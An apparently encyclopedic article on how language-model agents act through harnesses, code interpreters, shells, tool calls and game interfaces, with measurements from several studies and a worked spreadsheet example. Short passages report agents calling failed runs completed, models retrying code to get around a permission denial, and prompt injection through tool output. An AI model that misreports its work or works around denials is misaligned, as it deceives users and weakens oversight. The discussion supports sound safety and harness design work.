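# Code interpreters and game-action interfaces for language-model agents

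## How a language model acts through code and in games

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, send an email or move a character through a game. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 announcement of outside tools for its chatbot, that a model can only "emit text" out of the box and that another process must follow any instructions in that text.

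Engineers call that other process a *harness*. It is the software around a model that builds its prompts, carries out its actions and returns the results. A model and its harness together make an *agent*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness, and compares the software to the harness that directs a horse's strength to useful work. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as its standing instructions and list of tools, and "harness" only for the software that runs afterwards. The distinction rarely holds in practice, because that software keeps rebuilding the instructions and the list while it runs. Here, "harness" covers both. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and edit software.

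The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools an agent has, how much of its history the model receives, and when the work stops, all without changing the model. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. A good safety result in one harness is weak evidence about the model's safety in another.

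### One full cycle

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows Codex through a small job. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project.

The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which files and networks the agent's commands may access, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

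The model then writes an action. In Bolin's example, this is a few lines of JSON, a text format for labelled data, naming a tool called `shell` and giving it the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The action is still only text at this point and has no effect unless the harness runs it.

Next the harness checks the text and executes it. It may only confirm that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right type, or it may hold the command until the user approves it. Some harnesses also check whether a move is legal. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoHarness, a system that generates a layer of code between the model and the environment to filter out invalid actions before they run.

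Finally, the harness sends back the result of the action, called an *observation*, such as printed output, an error message, or a screenshot. Codex appends the contents of the README to the earlier prompt and sends it all to the model again. The model can now use the result of the first action to write a second, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of a tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

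Codex sends the full history with every request because the model's server keeps no record of the conversation for it. The history must fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The model therefore has only the information about its earlier actions that the harness sends.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the cycle a mathematical form. In slightly simplified notation:

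- Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ)
- Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)
- Sₜ₊₁ = Env(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Sₜ is the complete state of the environment at step t, such as every file on a computer or every block in a game world. The function Φ passes only part of it, the observation Oₜ, to the agent. The model chooses an action Aₜ based on its memory Mₜ and its written reasoning Zₜ. The "~" and the π mean that it samples from a range of possible actions, so the same situation can produce different actions on different runs. The environment then moves to a new state. Most problems arise because the action operates on the full state, but the model has seen only part of it.

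### Five forms of action

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) calls the outgoing side of a harness the action interface. It maps the model's output to operations a computer can execute. The incoming side, the observation interface, turns raw signals into something a model can use. The five forms of action below differ in what the model has to write and in how much work other software does with that output.

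Suppose a character in a simple game stands ten steps south of a closed door, and the goal is to open it. The function and program names in the table are invented.

| Form of action | What the model writes | What produces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Structured tool call | `{"name": "walk", "arguments": {"direction": "north", "steps": 10}}`, and after the result a second call, to `open` | The harness finds the named function and runs it with those arguments |
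| Script | `while not at("door"): walk("north", 1)` and then `open("door")` | A code interpreter runs the whole program |
| Shell command | `gamectl walk north 10 && gamectl open door` | The shell starts a program that controls the game |
| Game API call or semantic action | `bot.open(nearest("door"))`, or the named move `interact` | The game's own functions act, or fixed software translates the move into a key press |
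| Keyboard-and-mouse control | Hold W for two seconds; after a new screenshot, press E | The harness passes the key presses to the game as a keyboard would |

A *structured tool call* runs one named function, and the model gets the result before choosing its next action. A *script* can call many functions, repeat them and choose between them without returning to the model. The script in the table would open the door with a single action, but if there were no door, it would keep moving the character north until something else stopped it. A *shell* is a command-line interface through which a model can run programs and change files. A *game API* is a set of functions through which a program reads a game's state and controls a character. A *semantic action* is a named move, such as jump, that fixed software turns into key presses. With *keyboard-and-mouse control*, the model receives only images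 of the screen and has to work out from them whether two seconds of walking were enough.

These forms can contain one another. Bolin's `cat README.md` is a shell command sent inside a structured tool call, and a script often contains calls to a game API. A safety reviewer therefore learns little from hearing that an agent "only uses structured calls". If one of the functions is `shell` and it accepts any command, the JSON format doesn't restrict which commands the agent can issue.

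### Knowing how, being able and being allowed

An *affordance* is something that an interface makes it possible for a model to do. Norman's *Affordances and Design* traces the word to the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who used it in the 1970s for the actions that the world makes possible for a person or an animal. Gibson meant a relationship between the world and the person or animal, which exists whether or not anybody notices or wants it. Norman later brought the term into design, but came to think he should have said "perceived affordance", because designers care chiefly about what users believe they can do.

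The distinction between perceived and actual affordances is useful for language-model agents. A model perceives what a tool can do largely through the tool's description in the prompt. Codex, for example, describes its shell tool as one that runs a command and returns the output. What the tool actually makes possible depends on the machine, including which programs are installed, which passwords have been left in files, and whether there is a network connection. The tool's builder may never have listed these possibilities.

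In AI safety, affordances are distinct from capabilities and permissions, though people often confuse the three. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* defines affordances as the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, which determine the capabilities it has a chance to express. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds permissions, the authorizations that govern how a system may use those opportunities. For example, a model may know the command for deleting a folder, which is a capability. In a plain chat window, it can only write the command as text. Access to a shell gives it the affordance to run the command, but if the operating system doesn't let that shell alter the folder, the model lacks permission and the command fails.

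An agent needs both affordances and permissions to act. In the *Playbook*'s example, a system may be able to reach and read a social media site but lack permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. Capability is harder for the person deploying the system to adjust than either of these, because it comes with the model. Affordances and permissions are set in software, and the *Playbook* recommends limiting both to what the task strictly needs, though it acknowledges that an agent with fewer affordances is also less useful.

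An instruction in the prompt to leave a folder alone may influence what a model writes, but only the surrounding software can block an attempt to access the folder. Codex describes its restrictions in the prompt and also runs shell commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so a file that the sandbox blocks may still be accessible through one of them.

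### From function calls to computer use

Researchers had connected models to tools before 2023. In robotics, SayCan used a language model to choose among a robot's ready-made skills, and Code as Policies had the model write the robot's control program in Python. In March 2023, ChatGPT plugins brought several kinds of connection to a mass product at once. Outside companies could publish machine-readable descriptions of their functions, which ChatGPT received in its prompt. A web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. A *code interpreter*, a runtime that executes code the model writes and returns its output, ran Python without internet access. Its session lasted as long as the conversation.

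OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced structured calls for developers in general on June 13, 2023. A developer could describe functions in JSON, and a model trained for this would detect when a request called for one of them and fill in the arguments. For example, the model could turn a request to email Anya about coffee into a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body, but the developer's own code still had to send the email. Willison, in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, recognized this as the older ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. The same year, Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, used a model to write programs that moved its character.

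On October 22, 2024, Anthropic announced a model that could look at screenshots, move a cursor, click and type (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Willison (2024) noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that OpenAI hosted the machine on which its code interpreter ran, whereas Anthropic left developers to supply the computer. Whoever supplies the computer is also responsible for confining the model on it. Codex's command-line version, which OpenAI launched in April 2025, ran on users' own machines.

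Arunkumar and colleagues describe a move from fixed function calls to code as action and direct computer use. This seems right as a summary of what builders have come to rely on, but it oversimplifies the chronology, because OpenAI released its code interpreter three months before its function-calling interface. The larger change was in where the code ran. In 2023 it ran behind a firewall on a machine that OpenAI controlled, but two years later a model's commands could edit files on a user's laptop.

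### Why games, and why code

Minecraft gives players no goal beyond surviving and exploring. That openness attracted Jim Fan, one of Voyager's creators, who in NVIDIA's *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough* calls the game almost a "perfect primordial soup" for open-ended agents. A researcher can ask for anything in ordinary language and let the agent work for hours. Long tasks are useful tests because they show how errors build on one another, which a single question and answer cannot. Success is also easy to check, since the game's data record whether the agent has, for example, built a shelter by nightfall.

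A model's output varies from run to run, so one success is weak evidence, and Anthropic runs several trials of each test for that reason. Games make repeated trials easy because researchers can restore the same world and start again. However, good play in a world that anyone can restore is weak evidence of how an agent will treat things that can't be restored.

Code spread for other reasons. Fu and colleagues name three properties that suit it to connecting a model with its surroundings. It is executable, so a computer can run what the model wrote and report what happened. It is inspectable, so people and other programs can read it and trace its steps. It is also stateful, meaning that variables and files persist from one step to the next, whereas a model by itself starts afresh. Code also helps with calculation, because models are often good at proposing the steps but unreliable at performing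 them, while an interpreter does the arithmetic correctly. Perhaps the plainest reason is that a programming language can combine a few operations in ways that nobody listed beforehand, whereas a developer has to foresee each fixed function.

Many older business applications offer no functions for a program to call, so an agent has to use the screen, keyboard and mouse instead. Even when code runs successfully, the intended action may have failed. Fu and colleagues give the example of a robot reaching for an object beyond its grasp, where the program may finish without an error even though the object hasn't moved.

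### Who can see an action coming, and who can undo it?

Anyone responsible for an agent needs to know, for every interface, who can see what an action will do before it happens and who can undo it afterwards.

A reviewer can easily judge a call to `send_email` in advance because nearly everything that matters is in its arguments, the address and the message. A script is harder to judge because its effects can depend on the state of the machine. A reviewer may understand every line of a loop that deletes old files and still not know which files it will delete, since that depends on what is in the folder when the loop runs. Similarly, a reviewer can't judge a click at a particular point on the screen without the screenshot, and the screen may have changed since it was taken. The *Playbook* argues that permission to run arbitrary code takes the human out of the loop in practice, because the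 system can use that permission without anyone's knowledge. This is true of a harness that runs code immediately. A harness that waits for approval keeps a human involved, although someone who has already approved hundreds of commands is probably not reading each new one closely.

In June 2023 OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before an agent sent an email, posted online or bought something. It also warned that text returned by a tool could lead a model to take actions the user had not intended. This problem, called *prompt injection*, occurs when a model wrongly follows text in a file, web page or message as an instruction. An agent may therefore ask the user to approve an action the user never requested.

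Whether anyone can undo an action depends mostly on the environment, and much less on which of the five forms the action took. A player can reload a saved game, and a programmer who keeps earlier versions of a file can restore one, but nobody can take back an email once it is sent. Someone also has to notice that an action needs undoing, and the agent's closing message is not reliable evidence of what happened. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but someone has to check the airline's database to know whether the reservation exists.

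## Running a model's code step by step

The core of a code interpreter is small. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and then sketched a complete harness in about 90 lines of Python. Three of those lines run the model's commands. They start a process, wait at most 120 seconds, and return the exit code, the printed output and any error text. Most of the work in building an interpreter is deciding what to keep between runs and how much of the result to send to the model.

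### Starting a session

Developers can rent a runtime or supply their own. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a hosted runtime that gives each session its own virtual machine, with 1 GB of memory by default and up to 64 GB on request. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and Python 3.11.

The builder also has to decide how long the runtime lasts. In a persistent session, one Python process stays open, as in a notebook, and later code can use variables, imports and functions from earlier code. If each run gets a fresh process, nothing stays in memory and the model has to load its data again. Other setups keep some things between runs and lose others. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines, opens a new subshell for every command, so files are kept but a change of folder isn't. Anthropic's tool keeps files when a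 developer reuses a container, but it keeps Python variables only in its newer versions, and only when the model's scripts can call the developer's other tools.

Persistence prevents many errors. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports 1,213 errors from an agent's analysis code without persistence and 91 with it. Most of the 1,213 were references to nonexistent variables or conflicting definitions. A model refers to nonexistent variables when it writes code for a persistent session but the code runs in a fresh one, so part of the gap reflects that mismatch and might shrink with clearer instructions.

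The effect on task success is less uniform. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 240 simulated requests, such as scheduling meetings and planning trips, and compared running scripts in fresh sandboxes with running them in a persistent, notebook-like session. With the session, GPT 5.4's success rate rose from 71.5% to 80.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 84.2% to 82.9%. All three processed less than half as much distinct text with the session. That reduction can't all be attributed to persistence, because the notebook version also fetched tool descriptions only on demand and kept notes on past API errors. For the strongest models, the main reason to use a persistent session is to reduce the amount of text they process.

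People who use notebooks often lose track of which variables are current. Mao and colleagues argue that agents have less trouble with this because their history contains every piece of code in order. That holds only while the history stays in the prompt. Once a harness such as Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one, the session may contain a variable whose origin the model can no longer look up. The harness in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) partly fixes this by attaching a list of the variables that currently exist to every observation. Persistence also helps testers. *CaveAgent* (2026) checks an agent after as many as 40 turns by reading the session's variables directly instead of interpreting the agent's written answer.

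### Files, packages and the tool's description

OpenAI's tool automatically copies any files in the model's input into the container. After 20 minutes without use, the container expires and its files and Python objects are permanently lost. Anthropic's containers last 30 days, but each request starts a new one unless the developer passes back the old container's identifier. A long lifetime lets work continue the next day, but it also leaves sensitive data or a harmful file in place for longer.

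After each command, Anthropic's tool returns only the files at the top level of a special output folder. Files saved elsewhere stay in the container, so an agent can correctly report that it has written a PDF even though the user hasn't received it.

Anthropic's container has no internet access, so the model can use only the libraries already installed, such as pandas for tables. Letting the model install any library would give it access to ones nobody had anticipated, but would also bring in unreviewed code. Installation usually requires a network connection too. According to OpenAI's *Containers*, developers can switch this connection off or restrict it to chosen domains.

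The model then needs a description of this setup. OpenAI recommends calling the interpreter the "python tool" in prompts because its models recognize that name. The newest version of Anthropic's tool differs from the previous one only in its description, which states that each piece of Python has 90 seconds to run so that the model can plan long jobs around the limit. If scripts can call other functions, the description should also cover those functions' return values. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* explains that a model needs the format to write code that reads the results correctly.

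Missing and incorrect tool descriptions both cause problems. When a developer offers a shell on one machine alongside Anthropic's hosted interpreter on another, the model sometimes acts as if the two shared files. Anthropic suggests stating in the prompt that nothing carries over between the machines. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the editing tool is described as returning an error if the model tries to edit a file it hasn't read, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that enforces this. A safety reviewer who relied on the description would have counted a safeguard that didn't exist.

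### From text to a running process

The harness has to find the code in the model's output, either in the argument of a structured tool call or in a marked block within ordinary text. With marked blocks, the harness needs a rule for responses that contain more than one. The agent in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* runs only the first block, so a model that wrote two may later rely on results from the second, which never ran. Mini-SWE-Agent requires exactly one command per turn and stops after a set number of malformed responses in a row.

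An incomplete command can be worse than a malformed one because it may still run. Suppose a model is writing `rm -r /home/ana/project/old`, which deletes one folder, and reaches its output limit just after `project`. The fragment is a valid command that deletes the whole project. To prevent this, Pi, another open-source agent, does not run any tool call from a response cut off at the limit.

Code also needs a time limit, or an endless loop will hang the harness. When time runs out, the harness should stop the program and every process it started, as Mini-SWE-Agent does. Stopping the program doesn't undo its changes. If it was renaming 500 files, some will have new names and some old ones, so the model should inspect the folder before trying again.

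### Output, errors and stopping

Programs normally write results to standard output and error messages to standard error. They also end with a return code, where zero indicates success but means only that the program ended without reporting a failure. Anthropic's tool sends all three to the model.

Long output could fill the model's context window, so most harnesses shorten it. The 90-line sketch keeps the first 25,000 characters and adds a note that it has cut the rest. It puts standard output before standard error, so if a program prints 30,000 characters and then crashes, the model sees a failure code but not the error message. It would be safer to keep the beginning and the end, save the full output to a file, and tell the model where that file is.

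Alternatively, the model's own code can shorten the output. In an example from Anthropic, a script reads more than 2,000 expense items and prints only the two or three employees who exceeded their travel budgets, which reduces 200 KB of data to 1 KB. But the model never sees the items, so it can't notice a duplicate or an absurd amount. Anthropic therefore recommends the method less for tasks in which the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

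OpenAI describes a model that keeps rewriting failed code until it runs. This works well for a misspelled variable name. But if the code failed because it was denied permission, each new version may be an attempt to get around the denial, so the harness should treat the two cases differently.

Like Codex, most of the eleven agents stop at the first message without a tool call, but many also limit repetition or total use. The 90-line sketch allows 50 turns or $5 of model use. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool calls, while after three, OpenCode asks the user what to do. Claude Code and Codex had no automatic check for repetition in the versions that Barbaste and colleagues read. These limits reduce waste, but they don't establish that the work is finished. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, comes closer. If the model has changed code files and tries to finish without fresh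 evidence that they work, the harness makes it continue.

### A worked example

Suppose a user uploads a small, invented file called `orders.csv` and asks how much the office has paid.

| item | quantity | unit_price | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| notebooks | 12 | 3.50 | paid |
| pens | 40 | 0.85 | paid |
| lamps | 3 | 24.00 | paid |
| chairs | 2 | 1,150.00 | paid |
| monitor | 1 | 310.00 | cancelled |

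The harness places the file in a persistent Python session, and the model writes:

```python
import csv
total = 0.0
for row in csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")):
    if row["status"] == "paid":
        total += int(row["quantity"]) * float(row["unit_price"])
print(total)
```

The script handles three rows and fails on the chairs. The harness returns the error, which ends:

```
ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,150.00'
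```

This message contains what the model needs, since Python can't read a number with a comma in it. The model removes the comma. It also switches to `Decimal`, a number type that suits money, and prints each cost so that it can inspect them:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
costs = {}
for row in csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")):
    if row["status"] == "paid":
        price = Decimal(row["unit_price"].replace(",", ""))
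        costs[row["item"]] = int(row["quantity"]) * price
for item, cost in costs.items():
    print(item, cost)
print("total", sum(costs.values()))
```

```
notebooks 42.00
pens 34.00
lamps 72.00
chairs 2300.00
total 2448.00
```

To check the total, the model works in whole cents and by a different route. It adds up every order and then subtracts the cancelled one:

```python
def cents(row):
    price = row["unit_price"].replace(",", "").replace(".", "")
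    return int(row["quantity"]) * int(price)

rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))
everything = sum(cents(r) for r in rows)
cancelled = sum(cents(r) for r in rows if r["status"] == "cancelled")
print(len(rows), everything, cancelled, everything - cancelled)
```

```
5 275800 31000 244800
```

All five rows are present, and 275,800 cents minus 31,000 leaves 244,800, or 2,448.00. The check would catch a skipped row or an arithmetic error, but it can't show that the file is complete or that an order marked "paid" was really paid.

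The corrected script and the check both use `csv` without importing it, because the failed script had already imported it. In a fresh process they would stop with `NameError: name 'csv' is not defined`.

### What the interpreter adds, and what it puts at risk

Python's arithmetic is exact for whole numbers and for amounts of money stored as `Decimal`, but its ordinary decimal numbers, called floats, have small rounding errors. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Giving a model better arithmetic adds little danger by itself.

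A loop lets a few lines of code process a million rows, but one mistaken condition can delete a million records before the model gets any feedback. Libraries provide tested methods for statistics, images and many file formats, but some can also send email or control other computers, and any of them may contain malicious code.

Files and variables give the model storage outside its prompt, so it can work on data far larger than its context window. Someone who reads only the conversation may not see what is stored there. A stored instruction can also affect later sessions, so Hermes scans what its agent writes to long-term memory for signs of prompt injection.

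The interpreter also lets a model write new tools. In the example, the model could save `cents`, a small tool, and reuse it later. Hermes lets its agent write and improve reusable procedures in this way. Writing new tools probably widens the possible harm more than anything else on the list, because a reviewer who has approved a fixed set of functions hasn't approved the ones the model writes later. Even if the original set has no function for deleting files, a model that can run Python may write one.

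### Failures without an error message

The most dangerous failures produce a believable wrong answer. When the first script in the example stopped at the chairs, `total` already held 148.0 from the first three rows, and the persistent session kept that value. If the model had fixed the comma and rerun the loop without resetting `total` to zero, Python would have printed 2596.0, counting the notebooks, pens and lamps twice. Rerunning the final script in a fresh process is a quick way to find stale variables like this one.

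Truncation can mislead in the same way. If a model prints a table of 3,000 orders, receives only the first 800 and counts the cancelled ones by reading the output, its count covers only those 800. A clear note about the missing rows helps, but having the code count the cancelled orders is better.

Code can also run without errors but compute something other than what the user asked for. Without the test for "paid", the corrected script would have printed 2758.00, the value of all the orders including the cancelled monitor. The return code and error stream would have been the same as for the right answer, so only someone who compared the code with the request would have noticed the mistake.

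### When a different command runs

In all of those cases, the computer ran what the model wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied cases in which it ran something else. They use the term *intent-execution correspondence* to mean that the executed action matches what the text of the call means under the tool's rules. Intent here refers to the text of the call, not the user's goal, so a foolish command that runs exactly as written still counts as a match.

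A command passes through five stages on its way to a program. The harness encodes the call and wraps it in a command line. A shell parses that line, the operating system hands over the arguments, and the program parses them again. Any stage can mishandle a quotation mark or a backslash. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", may arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

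To find such changes, the researchers replaced the program that would have executed each old command with one that only recorded the text it received. Rerunning the commands would have been dangerous, since some of them delete or send things. Two different texts can mean the same thing, so the researchers then used the receiving software's own parser to decide whether the meaning had changed.

The main sample contained 47,828 shell calls from Claude Code and Codex, made by six developers at one company over 11 weeks on Windows. The study focused on 11,982 vulnerable calls, which had features that make a change possible, such as embedded code, backslashes or great length. Of these, 1,199 (10.0%) changed, or about 2.5% of the whole sample. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of vulnerable calls changed. When that tool altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 535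 of 663 cases (80.7%).

The rate depends heavily on how people work and on how the harness starts its programs. In sessions from two outside developers on Windows, only 7 of 657 vulnerable calls changed. On Linux, more than 160,000 commands that went to the shell as a single argument all arrived intact, but commands did change when a harness typed them into an interactive shell, as the agent Terminus-2 does. The 12.0% is therefore a poor estimate for agents in general, though all ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call.

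When changed calls did produce an error, the error message misled agents about the cause. Among 426 Bash and Python parsing errors in the main sample, Yang and colleagues traced 306 to the route and 84 to the model's own text. The other 36 arose in another program that the command had started. In all 306 cases, the message attributed the error to the agent's command. The agent recovered from 162 of them by retrying, and each success used 3.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as one clean request.

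The researchers also built a benchmark from the changes they had observed, including pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, and tested four models on it. Agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. In a separate test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a change to a software project with a message containing quotation marks, but the right message was saved in 1 of 39 runs. Human approval is also less reliable as a result, because a person sees the command before later stages change its text.

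Having the harness return both the original call and the altered one helped little, and two of the models did not improve significantly on tasks with several dependent steps. Preventing the alteration worked much better. The researchers' tool, INTACT, sends the command in a form that the faulty stage doesn't interpret, for example by putting it in a file for the shell to read. With the models' recorded actions held fixed, this corrected 137 of the 173 failures that involved a changed call and none of the 187 that didn't. Some commands have no safe form, such as a multi-line program sent to `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell that stops reading at the first line break. INTACT blocks these and tells the model why.

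## Choosing between structured calls, scripts and a shell

A model can often do the same job with a series of structured tool calls, one script or shell commands. All three can reach the same functions, but they differ in how many times the model has to run, how much text it reads, and how much the surrounding software can check before any action runs.

### One job done three ways

Suppose a manager asks which of 20 employees overspent on travel. Each function call returns one employee's expense records, which are 1,000 tokens long. The instructions and tool descriptions take up another 2,000 tokens. These figures are invented and leave out the short text of the calls.

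If the model requests one employee's records per turn, it needs 20 turns for the requests and one more for the answer. A harness such as Codex sends the whole history every time, so the model reads the first employee's records 20 times, the second's 19 times, and so on:

21 × 2,000 + 1,000 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 252,000 tokens

Many models can also put several structured calls into one response. The model then processes 2,000 tokens before making all 20 requests and 22,000 afterwards. A script can fetch the records in a loop, add them up and print only two or three names, so the records never enter the prompt.

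| How the model asks | Model turns | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 structured calls, one per turn | 21 | 252,000 |
| 20 structured calls in one response | 2 | 24,000 |
| One script | 2 | about 4,500 |

The cost varies less than these counts because providers charge less for repeated text that is cached. Anthropic says that a script making 20 calls saves at least 19 runs of the model, which is true only if the model would otherwise have made the calls one at a time.

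In *programmatic tool calling*, the model writes a script that calls several tools, and the script runs outside the model. *ProgAgent* (2026) contrasts this with direct tool calling, in which the harness adds every result to the prompt.

The developer can still see each call a script makes. In Anthropic's version, the script pauses whenever it calls one of the developer's tools, and the developer's software receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result. That software can therefore block a call even though the model that wrote the script isn't running at that moment.

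### How 150,000 tokens became 2,000

The best-known figure for the savings comes from an example Anthropic published in November 2025 about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which gives each agent a list of tools with their names, descriptions and inputs.

Suppose a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. With structured calls, the model receives the transcript as the result of one call and then has to write it all out again as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. The model's context also includes descriptions of all the agent's other tools, most of which are irrelevant to the request.

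In the code version, each tool is a file in a folder. The agent lists the folder, opens the files for the two tools it needs, and writes a short script that passes the transcript from one to the other. According to Anthropic, this cuts the total by 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000.

That is a single demonstration, for which Anthropic reports no set of tasks or success rate. The size of the saving depends on how many irrelevant tools the agent started with, and much of it doesn't require scripts. Anthropic also offers a search tool that finds tool descriptions on demand, and the model then makes ordinary structured calls. In a setup with more than 50 tools, this reduced the text loaded before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On tests with large tool libraries, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%.

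Anthropic measured a smaller average saving from programmatic tool calling. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, and accuracy rose by three to five points on two sets of questions. The 37% figure is the better starting point for planning a budget.

Keeping data out of the prompt also helps protect privacy. A script can copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model receiving them, although a reviewer who reads the conversation won't see them either.

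### CodeAct and the case for scripts

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach of Code as Policies and Voyager to agents in general. In its method, CodeAct, every action is a piece of Python.

A main argument for having a model write Python is that it can apply two tools to 50 files with one loop, whereas a model using JSON must make each call separately. Models have also been trained on much more Python than JSON in the formats that tool calls require.

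"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared Python with JSON and with plain text in a fixed pattern as formats for a model's actions. The comparison used 82 new tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning, most of which required several tools, and gave 17 models up to ten turns per task. Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, counting ties. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and 53.7% with the next best format. Python also needed up to 30% fewer actions.

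Some weaker models did worse with code. Claude Instant solved 31.7% of the tasks with JSON and 20.7% with Python. Most of the open models solved fewer than 5% in any format, so their results are weak evidence about which format is better. These models are all old, and newer ones have probably had much more training on structured calls, so the comparison needed repeating.

### Fourteen newer models

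*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two forms on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 entries from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

Scripts were at least as accurate as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The largest gain was 10.6 points, for two models of the GPT-5.6 family, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost about 20 to 27 points. Because of those losses, the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with scripts (77.0%) than with JSON (78.6%).

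The three models all failed because they wrote `\n`, a backslash followed by the letter n, where a script needed a line break. Programmers use `\n` to represent a line break inside a piece of text, but Python doesn't accept it between lines of code, so every script longer than one line stopped with a syntax error. The instructions had told the models to use real line breaks.

Patel and colleagues conclude that success with scripts depends on a model's generation. Release dates only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the fault, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from August 2025, did not. On a separate set of tasks, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better with scripts than with JSON, so the fault may also depend on how the harness prompts for code. The test was also harsher than normal use because it ended after one script, whereas a working agent would have received the syntax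 error and had a chance to correct it.

Scripts also scored an average of 14.1 points lower than JSON on the benchmark's parallel tasks, which require two or more independent calls. The newline fault explains much but not all of this gap. In larger batches of 7 to 48 calls, scripts matched or beat JSON for 13 of 14 models, mostly because both forms were perfect. Scripts had a clear advantage only in very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call in batches of up to 70, began to omit some at 72, and failed every task that required 100. It completed the 100-call tasks when it used a script. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls with either form, so the limit is specific to certain models rather than inherent to JSON.

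Scripts used more tokens than JSON in small batches because the instructions for writing scripts are longer. The two used about the same number of tokens at 26 calls. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and scripts used 3,535.

The most important limit of this study is that its functions were *stubs*, stand-ins that return the arguments they receive and do no work. One task is to find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. The stub doesn't return the circumference, so in the published example the model calls the circle function, calculates 2π × 7 itself, and passes that number to the square function. The scorer counts this as correct. In real work, the intermediate value might be a bank balance or a customer's address, which a model can't calculate and must not invent.

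The study therefore measures how well models write calls, not how well they use the results. The additional tests were small, with 31 to 52 tasks each, and some of their results have margins of more than 16 points either way. On 52 tasks with chains of dependent calls, for instance, scripts raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 80.8% to 96.2% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.5% to 73.1%.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found that, with real functions, including a description of what each one returns changed the success of scripts by up to 40 points for some agents but made no such difference for others. These descriptions are easy to add, so a builder can try them before deciding that a model is bad at scripting.

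### Six sets of tools for the same repairs

In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (August 2026), Xu, Saghir and colleagues asked Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix 65 reported bugs from open-source projects. Each model tried every bug ten times with each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs.

All six sets gave the models roughly the same abilities, arranged differently:

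- a shell alone
- a shell with four small structured tools, for searching files, viewing part of a file, replacing a piece of text and creating a file
- a shell with a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language
- Python alone
- a shell with a tool for recording hypotheses
- a shell with a notepad

Each model's success rate was similar with all six. The notepad and the hypothesis tool changed little, because the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway. With the search tool, the models opened more of the relevant files and also more irrelevant ones, but their final repairs were much the same.

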